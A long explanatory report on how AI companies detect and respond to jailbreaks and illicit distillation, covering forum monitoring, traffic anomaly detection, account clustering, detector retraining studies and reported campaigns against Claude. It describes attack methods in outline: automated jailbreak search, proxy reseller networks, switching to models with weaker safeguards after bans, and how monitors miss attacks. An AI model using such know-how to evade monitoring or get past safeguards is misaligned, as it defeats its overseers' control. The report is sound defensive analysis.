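Hacker forums have a longer record than Twitter. *You Might Have Known It Earlier* (Paladini, Ferro and colleagues, 2024) compared 88 million posts from 34 forums with about 75,000 security reports and news articles, covering 2002 to early 2023. Most of the posts came from the Cambridge collection that Hughes and colleagues used to study criminals' interest in AI. The researchers used a language model to pick out terms such as the names of malicious programs and hacking groups, then compared when each term first appeared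 on a forum and in a report. The model recognised terms in forum text with a precision of 82% and a recall of 85%, but these figures don't measure how well anyone could have predicted an attack.

Of the terms, 64.7% appeared on forums before they appeared in reports. One program for spying on infected computers was discussed only on forums for about three years before it appeared in a report. For terms that first appeared on forums in each year up to 2012, the median lead was between four and nine years. It then fell steadily, and by 2016 the median term had appeared in a report before it reached the forums. Paladini and colleagues suggest that police attention, private messaging apps and better-funded security firms could all have contributed to the decline.

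Some of this decline comes from the dataset's fixed start and end dates. A term that first appeared on a forum in 2005 could appear in a report up to 18 years later, but at most three years earlier. For a term from 2020, the imbalance is reversed. The median would therefore probably have fallen somewhat even if the forums had stayed equally quick.

The very long leads are not much use as warnings either, because a defender can't do much with a name that will matter in eight years, and the first report about a program may come long after the first attack. Only about 4% of the terms appeared in both places within 30 days of each other, so the short leads an AI company could use were rare.

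### Which signs carry over to AI

*Predicting enterprise cyber incidents using social network analysis* (2018) found that discussions of particular flaws predicted attacks better than the amount of posting or the posters' positions in their social network. An AI company should therefore pay more attention to one post that names a model and gives a method than to a general rise in talk about jailbreaks.

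Dramatic words can be misleading signs of an attack. Sabottke and colleagues found that "0day", a term for a flaw that attackers exploit before its disclosure, was associated with public demonstrations but not with real attacks. "Patch" was associated with real attacks, because people were urging one another to install a fix. For jailbreaks, the closest equivalent to "patch" may be a complaint that a jailbreak has stopped working. Such a complaint suggests that people had been using the jailbreak, but the warning comes late.

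Analysts can also record how far an attack has developed. *Cream Skimming the Underground* (2023) trained software to sort forum threads about known flaws into demonstrations, ready-made attack tools and actual use. The same stages would suit jailbreaks. First someone shows that a prompt worked once, then someone packages it with instructions or software, and then other people report using it. The post that first packages a jailbreak is probably the most valuable to catch, because unskilled users can join in from that point.

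The author's track record also helps. Sabottke and colleagues ranked Twitter users by how informative their past tweets about exploited flaws had been. A classifier that used only tweets from the top 20% had comparable precision and was harder to fool with planted tweets, although relying on a few accounts gives attackers more reason to hijack each one. *Early Warnings of Cyber Threats in Online Discussions* (2018) combined security experts' tweets with posts from hacker forums. An AI company could similarly combine posts from researchers who publish jailbreaks openly with posts from criminal forums.

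Other parts of the method don't transfer to jailbreaks. Jailbreaks have no catalogue numbers, so analysts have to match edited versions of the same prompt by similarity, as Shen and colleagues did. No public equivalent of Symantec's signatures shows which jailbreaks people have actually used, so outsiders can't calculate a predictor's precision or recall. An AI company could calculate them privately from its own logs.

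A company that runs its own AI model can change the safeguards for everyone at once, while a software maker's customers may take months to install a fix. Three days' warning could therefore be enough for an AI company that has confirmed a jailbreak and can retrain its classifier quickly, though it would be nearly useless to a firm that has to update millions of computers.

### Attackers who never post

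Some of the most capable attackers, such as a state's hackers, don't need strangers' help on forums. They have colleagues, a budget and good reasons for secrecy. The clearest case in Paladini and colleagues' data is EternalBlue, an attack tool built by the US National Security Agency. They found no mention on the forums of the flaw it exploited before the tool leaked in 2017. Hackers and security experts then began discussing the flaw at almost the same time.

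Political operations may not need a jailbreak. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a group of ChatGPT accounts connected to Rybar, a Russian-origin network. The operators used the model to translate and to write posts and short comments, which accounts on X and Telegram then published. These are ordinary writing tasks, so the operators had little reason to ask a forum for help. Anyone could see the comments, but only after the operators had misused the model.

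Companies that practise illicit distillation have just as little reason to post on forums, although a proxy reseller that supplies them may advertise. In an update covering the last quarter of 2025, Google Threat Intelligence Group reported an increase in attempts to extract its models' abilities through distillation.

Automated search removes the need for a community of testers. *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant* cites a method in which one model writes jailbreaks for another and refines them without human input. It also cites a program that generated variants of weak starting prompts and succeeded more than 90% of the time against ChatGPT and Llama-2, an open model from 2023. Newer models resist better, as Franco's tests of Fable 5 showed. But software can make thousands of attempts, and its operator can start using a successful jailbreak the same afternoon, so the jailbreak may never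 appear on a forum.

Forum monitors can still watch for the search programs themselves, since researchers often publish the code. A company can run such a program on its own model before attackers do. But the program may produce different wording on each run, so engineers can't count on having a shared phrase to search for in the logs.

Attackers who don't post also distort any average lead time. Suppose a company looks back at ten attacks and finds outside posts for four of them, with lead times of 20, 10, 5 and −5 days. The average is 7.5 days, but the company had a chance of advance warning for only three of the ten attacks, because six left no post and the post about another came after it was already widespread.

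## How is outside intelligence combined with traffic anomaly detection?

Attackers who never post on a forum still have to send requests to the model, so a company can look for them in its own traffic. Anomaly detection models ordinary use and flags whatever departs from it. It can reveal an attack that nobody has mentioned in public, but it also flags a lot of harmless activity, and analysts usually can't tell from a flag alone what an odd pattern means. They can sometimes find the explanation in a forum post.

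Outside intelligence and traffic anomaly detection can guide each other. Engineers can use a post about a new jailbreak to decide which conversations to search, and when a strange group of accounts appears in the traffic, analysts have a reason to find out who is selling access to those accounts.

### Signs of coordination in the traffic

The most obvious sign of a coordinated attack is a burst of similar prompts. Software has to match prompts by meaning because people edit what they copy. It converts each prompt into a list of numbers, with similar numbers for texts that have similar meanings. A sudden burst of similar prompts is worth investigating, especially if the accounts have never sent anything like them before. It may still be innocent, since a class of students with the same assignment also produces a burst, as does a popular app that attaches the same instructions to every request.

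Synchronised timing is harder to explain as ordinary use, because people sleep, take breaks and type at different speeds, while accounts that one program controls often start and stop together. In February 2026, Anthropic reported that accounts it attributed to the Chinese AI company DeepSeek sent synchronised traffic, followed identical patterns and shared payment methods. Anthropic thought the operator was spreading work across the accounts to get more done, keep the service reliable and avoid detection.

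Billing records can also reveal a network. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI advise AI companies to compare what each account uses with what it pays for. They also recommend watching for new accounts that go straight to their maximum usage, and for traffic on the scale of a large business.

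Some abuse is visible only at this level. In September 2026, Anthropic described a China-based studio that ran more than 20 dating apps and used Claude to play the people on them. Over two weeks in April, more than 4,700 invented personas talked to at least 25,000 users, although the studio advertised its service as fully human. Its instructions to Claude looked like those of an ordinary role-play app. According to Anthropic, no single exchange revealed the deception or how the studio made money, so a classifier guard could have read every message and found nothing to block.

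### How accounts become a graph

Engineers find such networks by drawing a graph in which each account is a point and each shared detail is a line between two points. Suppose accounts A and B use the same payment card, B and C sign in from the same rented server, and C and D send the same 900-word instructions within a minute of each other. A and D share no details, but they are linked through B and C, so engineers can examine all four accounts as if they were one customer.

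For example, Anthropic counted almost 300,000 requests that Moonshot, another Chinese AI company, relayed to Claude over ten days through 5,380 accounts. That is fewer than six requests per account per day, which is less than many ordinary users send. The combined total of about 30,000 a day is much harder to mistake for ordinary use.

When linking accounts, engineers give more weight to details that few accounts share. Two accounts with the same payment card probably have the same owner, but 3,000 accounts with the same network address may belong to students at one university.

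They also need to avoid linking accounts that match by coincidence. The software compares accounts in pairs, and a million accounts make about 500 billion pairs. If one pair in 100,000 shares some detail by chance, the graph will contain five million false links, enough to join nearly all the accounts into one useless cluster. If engineers require two matching details, each equally likely to match by chance, they should expect only about 50 false links. This works only if the two details are independent. Network address and working hours, for example, are not independent, because colleagues share both simply by working in the same office.

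A single bad link can still merge two unrelated groups. One remedy is to look for groups with many links among their members, much as Shen and colleagues did to sort edited jailbreaks into families.

A graph also stays useful after a ban, because new accounts may share details with the old ones. Anthropic traced the logins of one recently created account to proxies that a banned account farm had also used. The account turned out to be a reseller's relay, through which more than a dozen unrelated customers exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude within days. One of them had used it to draft a grant application for research on poxviruses. Anthropic's classifiers hadn't blocked that work, so checking the conversation alone would not have exposed the relay. A cluster may reflect only shared access, though, and nothing suggests that these customers were working together.

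### Ten million conversations and one forum post

A numerical example helps show the effect of an outside clue. Suppose a model has 10 million conversations a day, and 100 of them use a new jailbreak. A detector that catches 95% of these and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless conversations would find 95 jailbreaks and raise about 10,000 false alarms. At three minutes per alarm, reading them all would take about 500 hours.

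Then an analyst finds the jailbreak on a forum. Engineers search the day's traffic for conversations that resemble the post. The search returns 2,000, of which 80 use the jailbreak. When they run the same detector on only these 2,000, it finds 76 of the 80 and raises about two false alarms. One person can read all 78 flagged conversations in four hours.

| What the detector reads | Conversations | Using the jailbreak | Caught | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
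|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All traffic | 10,000,000 | 100 | 95 | About 10,000 | 0.9% |
| Lookalikes, 0.1% false positive rate | 2,000 | 80 | 76 | About 2 | 97% |
| Lookalikes, 5% false positive rate | 2,000 | 80 | 76 | About 96 | 44% |

The search raised the base rate from one conversation in 100,000 to one in 25, so by Bayes' rule the detector's alarms are more reliable, even though the detector hasn't improved.

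The second row is probably too optimistic, because it assumes that the detector's false positive rate is no higher on harmless lookalikes than on other conversations. Lookalikes might include a novelist's scene with similar wording, or a question from a worried user who pasted the post and asked what it does. These are harder to classify than a request for a recipe. If the false positive rate on lookalikes is 5%, the detector will raise about 96 false alarms along with its 76 hits. Reading all 172 conversations would take less than nine hours, which is still far more manageable than reading 500.

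However, the search misses 20 of the 100 conversations, perhaps because the users translated or rewrote the jailbreak. The detector misses another four among the lookalikes, so the company overlooks 24 in total, compared with five when the detector checks every conversation. Engineers can recover some of these by checking the other conversations of the 76 accounts they caught (if each conversation came from a different account), then any accounts linked to those accounts in the graph. This would find a user who tried the posted wording first and a translation later.

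The company can also keep the detector running on all traffic and let software handle most of the alarms. Staff would then read only the alarms that match an outside clue or come from a suspicious cluster. This keeps some protection against jailbreaks that never appear on a forum.

### Lowering the alarm level after a warning

A forum post can also tell a company to be more suspicious for a while. One way to do this uses CUSUM, short for "cumulative sum", a rule that statisticians devised in the 1950s for quality control in factories. It adds up small increases that would look unremarkable one at a time:

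*S*(*t*) = max(0, *S*(*t* − 1) + *x*(*t*) − *m* − *k*)

Here *x*(*t*) is the count for the current hour, such as the number of conversations that resemble a known kind of jailbreak. The usual hourly count is *m*, and *k* is an allowance for ordinary variation. The running total *S* starts at zero, grows when *x*(*t*) is above *m* + *k*, shrinks when *x*(*t*) is below that, and never drops below zero. An alarm goes off when *S* reaches a chosen level.

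If the usual count is 20 and the allowance is 5, only the part of each count above 25 adds to the total.

| Hour | Count | Calculation | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22 | 0 + 22 − 25 = −3, raised to 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 31 | 0 + 31 − 25 | 6 |
| 3 | 38 | 6 + 38 − 25 | 19 |
| 4 | 45 | 19 + 45 − 25 | 39 |
| 5 | 50 | 39 + 50 − 25 | 64 |

With an alarm level of 40, the alarm misses by one in hour four and goes off in hour five. If the team has lowered the level to 20 because of a forum warning, it goes off in hour four.

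The gain is more than an hour when an attack grows slowly. If the count rose to 27 and stayed there, the total would increase by two an hour, reaching 20 after ten hours and 40 after twenty.

A lower alarm level causes more false alarms. Three slightly busy hours with counts of 33, 32 and 31 bring the total to 21, which sets off an alarm at level 20 but not at level 40. How often this happens depends on how much ordinary traffic varies. If hourly counts follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10, and each hour is independent of the last, a common approximation gives one false alarm every two weeks at level 40 and one every day and a half at level 20.

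A team could probably put up with four or five false alarms in the week after a credible warning, but it might start to ignore them if they continued all year. The team can use the outside post to decide when the extra work is worthwhile. Engineers should also calculate *m* from traffic before the warning, because if the average includes the attack, the attack will start to look normal.

### How quickly detectors become outdated

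Unlike the detector in these examples, real detectors get worse over time because people keep inventing jailbreaks. In *JAILBREAKSOVERTIME*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) measured how fast this happens and tested two remedies. Their dataset contains 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts from February to December 2023. Privacy restrictions prevented them from using real traffic from AI companies, which would have been better.

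About 3,000 of the jailbreaks came from archived copies of a website where users voted on universal jailbreaks. For each day, the researchers drew ten at random. Half the time they favoured jailbreaks with the most votes, to imitate novices, and half the time those gaining votes fastest, to imitate experienced users. The other 900 or so came from Shen and colleagues' collection. The team had to re-sort that collection because only about a third of the entries it examined were universal jailbreaks. Many of the rest were long stories written to get one kind of explicit scene.

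The researchers trained a detector on the first month and left it unchanged. Over the next nine months, the share of jailbreaks it missed rose more than twentyfold, from 0.2% to 5.5%. A company that relied on such a detector would still have caught most familiar attacks at the end of the year.

Next, the team retrained the detector every week on its own labels. The previous week's version labelled the new prompts, and the researchers added those labels to the training data as though they were correct. This worked because jailbreaks changed slowly enough for the previous week's detector to recognise nearly all the new ones. The retrained detector caught 99.7% of jailbreaks at a false positive rate of 0.1%. Weekly retraining with correct human labels did no better, and the unchanged detector caught 95.8%.

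This method, called self-training, needed enough human labels at the start. When the researchers began with one week of labels instead of a month, the detector couldn't reach a false positive rate of 0.1%. At 0.3%, its detection rate was 97.3% with weekly retraining and 95.6% with monthly retraining. To save money, the researchers also tried retraining on only the half of the data that the detector was least sure about. At a false positive rate of 1%, this lowered the detection rate from 99.8% to 97.8%, which was slightly worse than not retraining at all.

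Self-training would probably be harder with a company's real traffic. About one prompt in six in the dataset was a jailbreak, so nearly all the prompts the detector labelled as jailbreaks were jailbreaks. In the example of 10 million conversations, only one in 100,000 is a jailbreak. At the same false positive rate of 0.1%, about 99% of the new "jailbreak" labels would be wrong, and the detector would learn to flag harmless conversations. Engineers could accept only the labels with the highest scores, but those would mostly be jailbreaks the detector already recognised well. Confirmed jailbreaks from forums don't have this problem, because someone has tested them.

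The dataset is also repetitive. The researchers made the 3,000 prompts by combining only 76 jailbreaks from the website with different harmful questions. Real users edit what they copy, so there would be more variety for a detector to handle in practice.

The second remedy, active monitoring, examines what a prompt does instead of how it is worded. Software first checks whether the model's answer was harmful. If so, another model separates the reusable part of the prompt from the harmful question. The software then attaches that reusable part to ten other harmful questions, each about a different kind of harm, and runs them on a small model. If the answers cover at least five kinds of harm, the software flags the prompt as a universal jailbreak.

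Active monitoring caught 95.9% of the jailbreaks that had produced harmful answers, at a false positive rate of 1%. The self-trained detector did better on these familiar jailbreaks. But the team also tested two types of automated attack that weren't in the dataset. Among the attempts that produced harmful answers, active monitoring caught 51% of one type and 79% of the other, while the self-trained detector caught 10% and 14%.

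With a false positive rate of 1%, active monitoring would raise about 100,000 false alarms in 10 million conversations. Piet and colleagues therefore suggest using it to find possible threats for analysts to review, and doubt that it is accurate enough to retrain a detector automatically. Active monitoring seems better suited to checking a few thousand conversations that resemble forum posts, or the posts themselves, because analysts already have a reason to suspect a jailbreak there.

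The study covers only human-written universal jailbreaks that fit in a single message, and it assumes that attackers don't adapt to the detector. Nearly all the jailbreaks came from public sites, so the results don't show how well either method would catch those shared privately. Self-training worked in 2023 because jailbreaks changed slowly, which may no longer be true now that software can generate and test new ones without a community.

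### The campaigns against Claude

The most detailed public cases of account clustering concern illicit distillation. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In September, Anthropic described further campaigns by seven Chinese companies and gave volumes for five of them.

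| Company | Disclosed | Period | Exchanges | Accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | February | Not given | Over 150,000 | Not given separately |
| Moonshot | February | Not given | Over 3.4 million | Hundreds |
| MiniMax | February | Not given | Over 13 million | Not given separately |
| Alibaba | September | May to July | Over 151 million | Nearly 5,000 in the first of two main groups |
| Moonshot | September | May to July | Over 23 million | 5,380 in one ten-day relay |
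| DeepSeek | September | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | Not given |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | September | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | 273 over ten days |
| Xiaomi | September | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | Over 1,500 |

The figures are hard to compare because the periods differ. DeepSeek's total is about 80 times larger in September than in February, but that may be because Anthropic became better at recognising DeepSeek's traffic.

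In an earlier letter to US senators, sent in June, Anthropic reported nearly 29 million exchanges by Alibaba through 25,000 fake accounts, according to *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude* (Constantin, 2026). That campaign ran from 22 April to 5 June (Uren, 2026, *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*). This period overlaps with the September figure's, so the totals can't be added together. Both totals could be right if Alibaba's traffic then grew to more than two million exchanges a day, which is plausible because Anthropic reports a peak of nearly three million a day from more than 3,500 accounts. Anthropic may also have linked more of the earlier traffic to Alibaba after June.

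Grouping accounts doesn't reveal who controls them, so in February Anthropic used different evidence to identify each company. It used request metadata to trace DeepSeek's requests to specific researchers there. Moonshot's campaign was harder to recognise because it used several types of account, but its request metadata matched the public profiles of senior staff. For MiniMax, Anthropic combined request metadata with evidence about infrastructure, then compared the campaign's timing with the company's public product plans.

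The MiniMax case is also the best public example of early warning from inside traffic. Anthropic detected the campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

In its September report, Anthropic states "high confidence" in these attributions, but outsiders can't check them because it hasn't published the underlying records. The report gives more detail about what each company did with Claude than about how Anthropic identified the companies.

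Other sources lend some support. According to Lawfare, OpenAI and Google also said in February that they had been victims of distillation attacks. In September, a joint advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI accused six Chinese companies, five of which Anthropic had also named. The agencies don't say how much of their information came from the AI companies, so the advisory may not be independent confirmation. The agencies also claim that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train its Kimi K3 model, but Anthropic's account of Moonshot's relay names only Opus models. Shen (2026) reports in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* that when US officials made claims about Kimi K3 in July, researchers objected that they had seen no evidence.

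### Where the traffic went after bans

When Anthropic banned Alibaba's first group of accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to the second. Some of the accounts Alibaba used also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. This suggests that the companies used the same proxy resellers, so a ban aimed at one company could disrupt others.

Resellers plan for such losses. In February, Anthropic described networks that spread traffic across Anthropic's API and other companies' cloud platforms and replaced each banned account with a new one. The NSA, CISA and FBI report that some customers switch automatically to another route when one stops working.

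A smaller case shows how fast people can return after a ban. In May 2026, Anthropic's biology classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application about making a virus more dangerous. Investigators traced the request to a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to Claude from countries Anthropic doesn't serve. Anthropic banned the associated accounts and worked with partners to take down the relay networks. The operator was back within days, and within weeks was using ordinary subscriptions under new identities to develop the platform.

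Attackers may also move to a different model. Zhipu gave up on collecting hacking data with Fable 5 after the model's safeguards interfered. Its staff switched to the older Opus 4.6 and another US company's leading model because they judged the safeguards on both to be weaker. If Anthropic had looked only at Fable's traffic, the attack would have seemed to be over.

However, a sudden move can help investigators. If one group of accounts stops and another takes up the same unusual task within hours, the two probably have the same operator. Engineers can add that link to the graph even if the groups share no payment or network details.

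### How the accused companies replied

The companies have said very little. Babu's *3 Chinese AI Firms Distilled Claude with 16 Million Interactions Says Anthropic* reports that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax did not immediately respond to Reuters in February. Alibaba hadn't answered a request for comment when the Chinese newspaper Global Times published Chen and Zhang's *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (2026) in June. A Taiwanese article by 林, *Kimi被指找Claude代答，中國AI自主能力受質疑* (2026), reports that after the September report, Moonshot declined to comment to Bloomberg and DeepSeek didn't reply to questions sent outside office hours.

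Others have defended them. Chen and Zhang quote Tian Feng, who called distillation a widely used technique and accused Anthropic of trying to hold back Chinese competitors. Tian used to run a research institute at SenseTime, one of the companies Anthropic accused in September.

China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the US claims about Kimi K3 in July, in a statement CSET translated as *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*. In September it called the US agencies' allegations groundless and described distillation as a neutral technique that American companies also use (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). The ministry made that reply the day before Anthropic published its September report, so it doesn't address the new details.

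Anthropic agrees that distillation is often legitimate. The dispute is over whether these companies collected Claude's answers secretly and through fraudulent accounts, which general statements about distillation don't resolve.

The most serious new allegation was that Moonshot and DeepSeek had passed their customers' requests to Claude without the customers' knowledge. Those requests included live passwords and internal company documents. The Information's *China Probes DeepSeek, Moonshot Over Potential Data Leaks to Anthropic* cites unnamed sources who say China's internet regulator is now investigating both companies over this. The investigation doesn't prove the allegation, but it suggests that Chinese officials take it more seriously than the ministry's public statements imply.

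### What did watching resellers add?

Proxy resellers have to find customers, so forum monitors have the best chance of seeing this part of the trade. But Anthropic doesn't credit a reseller's advertisement or a forum post with exposing a campaign in either of its disclosures. The outside help it mentions in February came from industry partners, public staff profiles and a public product plan.

The September report has more information about resellers, but it doesn't explain how Anthropic got it. According to Anthropic, SenseTime bought records of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors. The original users had used Claude through apps or routing services that saved and sold their conversations. Anthropic might have learned this from its own logs, because SenseTime used Claude to write the software that processed the data.

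Anthropic also reports that MiniMax set up its own reseller through a shell company. The service offers models from Anthropic and OpenAI but no Chinese ones, not even MiniMax's. Visitors could presumably see which models it offered, so someone may well have found this clue from outside. But an advertisement alone wouldn't have revealed the service's hidden owner.

According to ASIS, an association of security professionals, a US House committee found that Chinese users and firms kept their access to American models through proxies, resellers and intermediaries abroad. This finding helps a company decide what to look for, but it doesn't identify particular accounts.

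Outside monitoring could add more than these disclosures show. An analyst who finds a reseller's advertisement could buy a day's access and send Claude a harmless but unusual sentence. Engineers could then search the logs for that sentence, confirm which account the reseller used, and trace its links to the rest of the network. Anthropic hasn't said whether it does this.

Resellers' customers could also unintentionally help engineers identify the accounts behind a service. If customers complain on a forum that the service has stopped working just after a company bans a cluster of accounts, the service probably depended on that cluster. If the service keeps running, engineers know they have missed some accounts. One coincidence would prove little, since services fail for many reasons, but the same pattern after three or four bans would be strong evidence.

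Companies may detect more by sharing information with each other. A reseller that spreads its customers over several AI providers may send too little traffic to any one of them to stand out. The NSA, CISA and FBI therefore recommend comparing activity across model developers, cloud platforms and services that route requests between models. A reseller's advertisement can also help, because it often lists the models on sale, which investigators can use to identify other companies to contact.

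## What happens after a credible warning?

Once testers have reproduced a jailbreak that an analyst found on a forum, the company can search its logs for earlier uses, retrain its classifier guard, revoke stolen keys, ban accounts or warn other companies. It can also leave the attackers alone for a while and watch them. It will usually do several of these, in an order that depends mostly on how much harm the jailbreak could do.

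In its 2025 safeguards report, Anthropic says its response depends on how widely known the jailbreak is and how well it works across different questions without making the answers worse. It also weighs the resources each fix would need and the disruption to legitimate users.

### Rating the severity

After restoring Fable 5 in the summer of 2026, Anthropic published a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. The scale covers only jailbreaks that help with hacking. Amazon, Microsoft and Google are among the companies working on it with Anthropic, according to Quartz (2026).

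Reviewers score a jailbreak on four axes and add up the scores:

- **Capability gain** is how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have. The top score of 4 is for expert-level results with severe consequences. A zero ends the scoring, and the jailbreak is CJS-0.
- **Breadth** is how many different targets or kinds of attack the same technique works on. A technique that works on only one vulnerability scores zero.
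- **Ease of weaponization** is how little effort and skill with language models someone needs to turn the technique into a working attack, once they have it.
- **Discoverability** is how easily an attacker can get the technique in the first place.

A public forum post mainly affects a jailbreak's discoverability score. A jailbreak scores zero if a trusted researcher has reported it in confidence, and gets the full score if it is already public or so easy to find that it might as well be.

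Suppose a bounty hunter privately reports a jailbreak that gets a model to find several kinds of software flaws that most public tools miss. A month later, a stranger posts the same jailbreak on an open forum. The scores below are illustrative and assume that every axis runs from 0 to 4, as capability gain does.

| Axis | Reported in confidence | Posted on an open forum |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | 2 | 2 |
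| Breadth | 2 | 2 |
| Ease of weaponization | 2 | 2 |
| Discoverability | 0 | 4 |
| Total | 6 | 10 |

The jailbreak does what it did before, but far more people can now use it. If the levels divide the range fairly evenly, four extra points would move the jailbreak up about one level. The score for ease of weaponization stays the same because reviewers assume the attacker already has the technique. That score would rise if the post included a program that automated part of the attack. A team that wasn't watching forums might still be using the lower total.

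Scores can also fall without any change to the model. Anthropic gives the example of a jailbreak that gets a model to find Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software. The jailbreak would have been serious in December 2021, when no other tool could find the flaw. Today every scanner detects it, so the jailbreak adds no capability.

Adding the scores can rank a less harmful jailbreak above a more harmful one. With the same assumed ranges, a public, easy jailbreak that gives attackers very little help could score 1 + 1 + 4 + 4 = 10, while a secret one that gives experts powerful help with many kinds of attack could score 4 + 4 + 1 + 0 = 9. Reviewers may raise the final level, for instance if a jailbreak has no quick fix, but they cannot lower it. They can therefore raise the secret jailbreak's level if its score is too low, but they cannot correct a score that is too high for the public one.

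CNAS proposed a different set of axes in June 2026: universality, depth, unlocks and diffusion. Depth, which Anthropic's draft doesn't score separately, is whether a jailbreak works for one exchange, a long conversation or an agent's extended task. Diffusion resembles discoverability, but it distinguishes a published technique from a published prompt. That distinction is useful to forum monitors because applying a technique takes more work than pasting a prompt.

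### Searching past logs

The company can search past traffic to find out whether anyone has already used the jailbreak and what they got from it. If nobody has, the team can concentrate on the fix. If several accounts have been using it for weeks, investigators also need to read those conversations and decide whether anyone is in danger.

The search can go back only as far as the stored text does. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic is moving towards keeping data from its most capable models for 30 days. One reason is that hacking campaigns and weapons projects may consist of requests that each look harmless. Another is that attackers have used stolen accounts and API keys against the customers who owned them, and Anthropic caught several of these attacks only by looking across many requests. If attackers had used a jailbreak for six weeks before it appeared on a forum, a 30-day log would miss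 the first 12 days of use.

Some business customers have contracts under which the AI company keeps none of their text. *Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards* (Kovacs, 2026) describes a system that combines this arrangement with automated monitoring for misuse. Software can check these customers' requests as they arrive, but an engineer who later learns of a new jailbreak can't search past requests for it because the company has discarded them.

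### Retraining the guard from a few examples

A forum post may give the guard team only one example of a jailbreak, but attackers will soon use edited versions. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) tested whether a defence could learn to block a whole family of jailbreaks from a few examples. This approach, called rapid response, is meant to keep attacks from working for long, even though some will get through at first.

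The researchers used six kinds of automated jailbreak against three models, including GPT-4o, and gave the defences one or a few successful examples of each kind. In a step they call "proliferation", another language model summarised how an example worked, then wrote similar attempts for other harmful requests, about 1,000 for each kind of jailbreak. The researchers used the examples, the generated variants and a set of harmless prompts to build five defences.

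The most effective defense was a classifier guard retrained on one example of each kind of attack. It cut the success rate of new attacks of the same kinds by an average of 99.6%. The researchers also tested altered versions that the guard had never seen, to imitate attackers adapting to the fix. The guard cut the success rate of these versions by 93.6%.

Filters that match specific text patterns did nearly as well as the retrained guard on familiar attacks but much worse on altered ones. An engineer can write such a filter quickly from a forum post, and it may be worth using for a day or two, but the retrained guard should last longer. Generating more variants of each example also helped a lot, which suggests that a company can make up for a shortage of examples with computing power.

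All five defences increased refusals of harmless requests, measured on real prompts that people had sent to ChatGPT. The increase was smallest for the retrained guard, but its harmless training examples came from the same collection as the test prompts. The increase would probably be larger in a company's own use, because customers will ask about subjects that the training data doesn't cover.

Anthropic later tried the method on about 16,000 prompts from people who had attacked its guards. It sorted the prompts by date, generated variants of the older half, trained a guard on them and tested it on the newer half. The attackers' success rate fell from 11% to 0.53%. This test was more realistic than the one in 2024 because its attacks came from people trying to get past the guards.

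The retrained guard also blocked more harmless material. On a set of graduate-level biology questions, false positives rose from 17.9% to 21.5%. Much of this burden falls on biologists, though the fix was aimed at people who want weapons. Anthropic thought that training on more examples of harmless advanced biology could probably reduce the false positives.

Rapid response has become a backup for stronger guards. Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the first generation of these classifiers cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. The remaining attacks may be harder to block using one example, because they exploit weaknesses that the original training missed.

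The method also needs someone to supply the first example. Peng and colleagues assumed that a company could detect harmful answers after sending them. Anthropic is less likely to do so now that it has given offline monitoring a lower priority.

### How long repairs take

In May 2025, Anthropic said it could often fix a jailbreak within one to ten days by adjusting its classifiers. Attacks that revealed a fundamental weakness might need a new kind of defence, which would take weeks or months. Training a new classifier took 30 to 40 minutes and evaluating it took another hour or two, but deploying it could add days.

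In February 2026, Anthropic admitted that the jailbreaks it had learned of privately "took longer to remediate than we had hoped". It didn't say how long, so outsiders can't tell by how much it missed the ten-day mark. It promised to return to the subject in its next Risk Report, but the ai.rud.is account of that report gives no new repair times.

Anthropic didn't explain the delays either, though its procedures suggest some causes. Before it deploys a significantly changed guard, it usually pays bounty hunters to attack the new version. It also runs identical test prompts through its own service and the Amazon and Google cloud platforms to check that all three block the same content. These steps are sensible because a hasty fix could open a new gap or block thousands of customers. However, they take far longer than the training.

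Anthropic may also fix a public jailbreak faster than these delays suggest. Only the finders and Anthropic knew about these jailbreaks, and Anthropic considers public availability when deciding how quickly to respond. A team might reasonably spend three weeks on a careful fix for a secret jailbreak, but accept a cruder fix the same day if strangers were sharing the jailbreak.

Repair time limits how many jailbreaks a company can tolerate. If each public jailbreak stays usable for ten days, a new one every 50 days would mean that one is usable on 20% of days, the upper end of the 10 to 20% that Anthropic expected. If repairs take 30 days, a new one every 150 days would produce the same percentage.

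Some flaws are much quicker to fix. Burges Salmon, a law firm, describes two that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, found in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent. Under certain conditions, an attacker could control the agent during a session and impersonate the user. OpenAI fixed both flaws within one business day. The attack relied partly on conventional software flaws, which engineers can often correct in one place. A jailbreak instead exploits the blurred boundary between what a guard should block and allow, and moving that boundary affects other users.

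A company that is slow to make repairs can also lose control of the response. According to CNAS, the US government restricted Fable 5 in June 2026 after Anthropic did not immediately fix the reported jailbreak and disable access to the model.

### Revoking keys and banning accounts

Revoking a leaked API key takes minutes and cuts off everyone using it, including its rightful owner. If a hospital's software depends on the key, the software will stop working. The AI company therefore needs to reach the customer quickly and issue a replacement. If the key is exempt from the classifier guards, the company should still revoke it at once, because the harm a thief could do far outweighs the customer's inconvenience.

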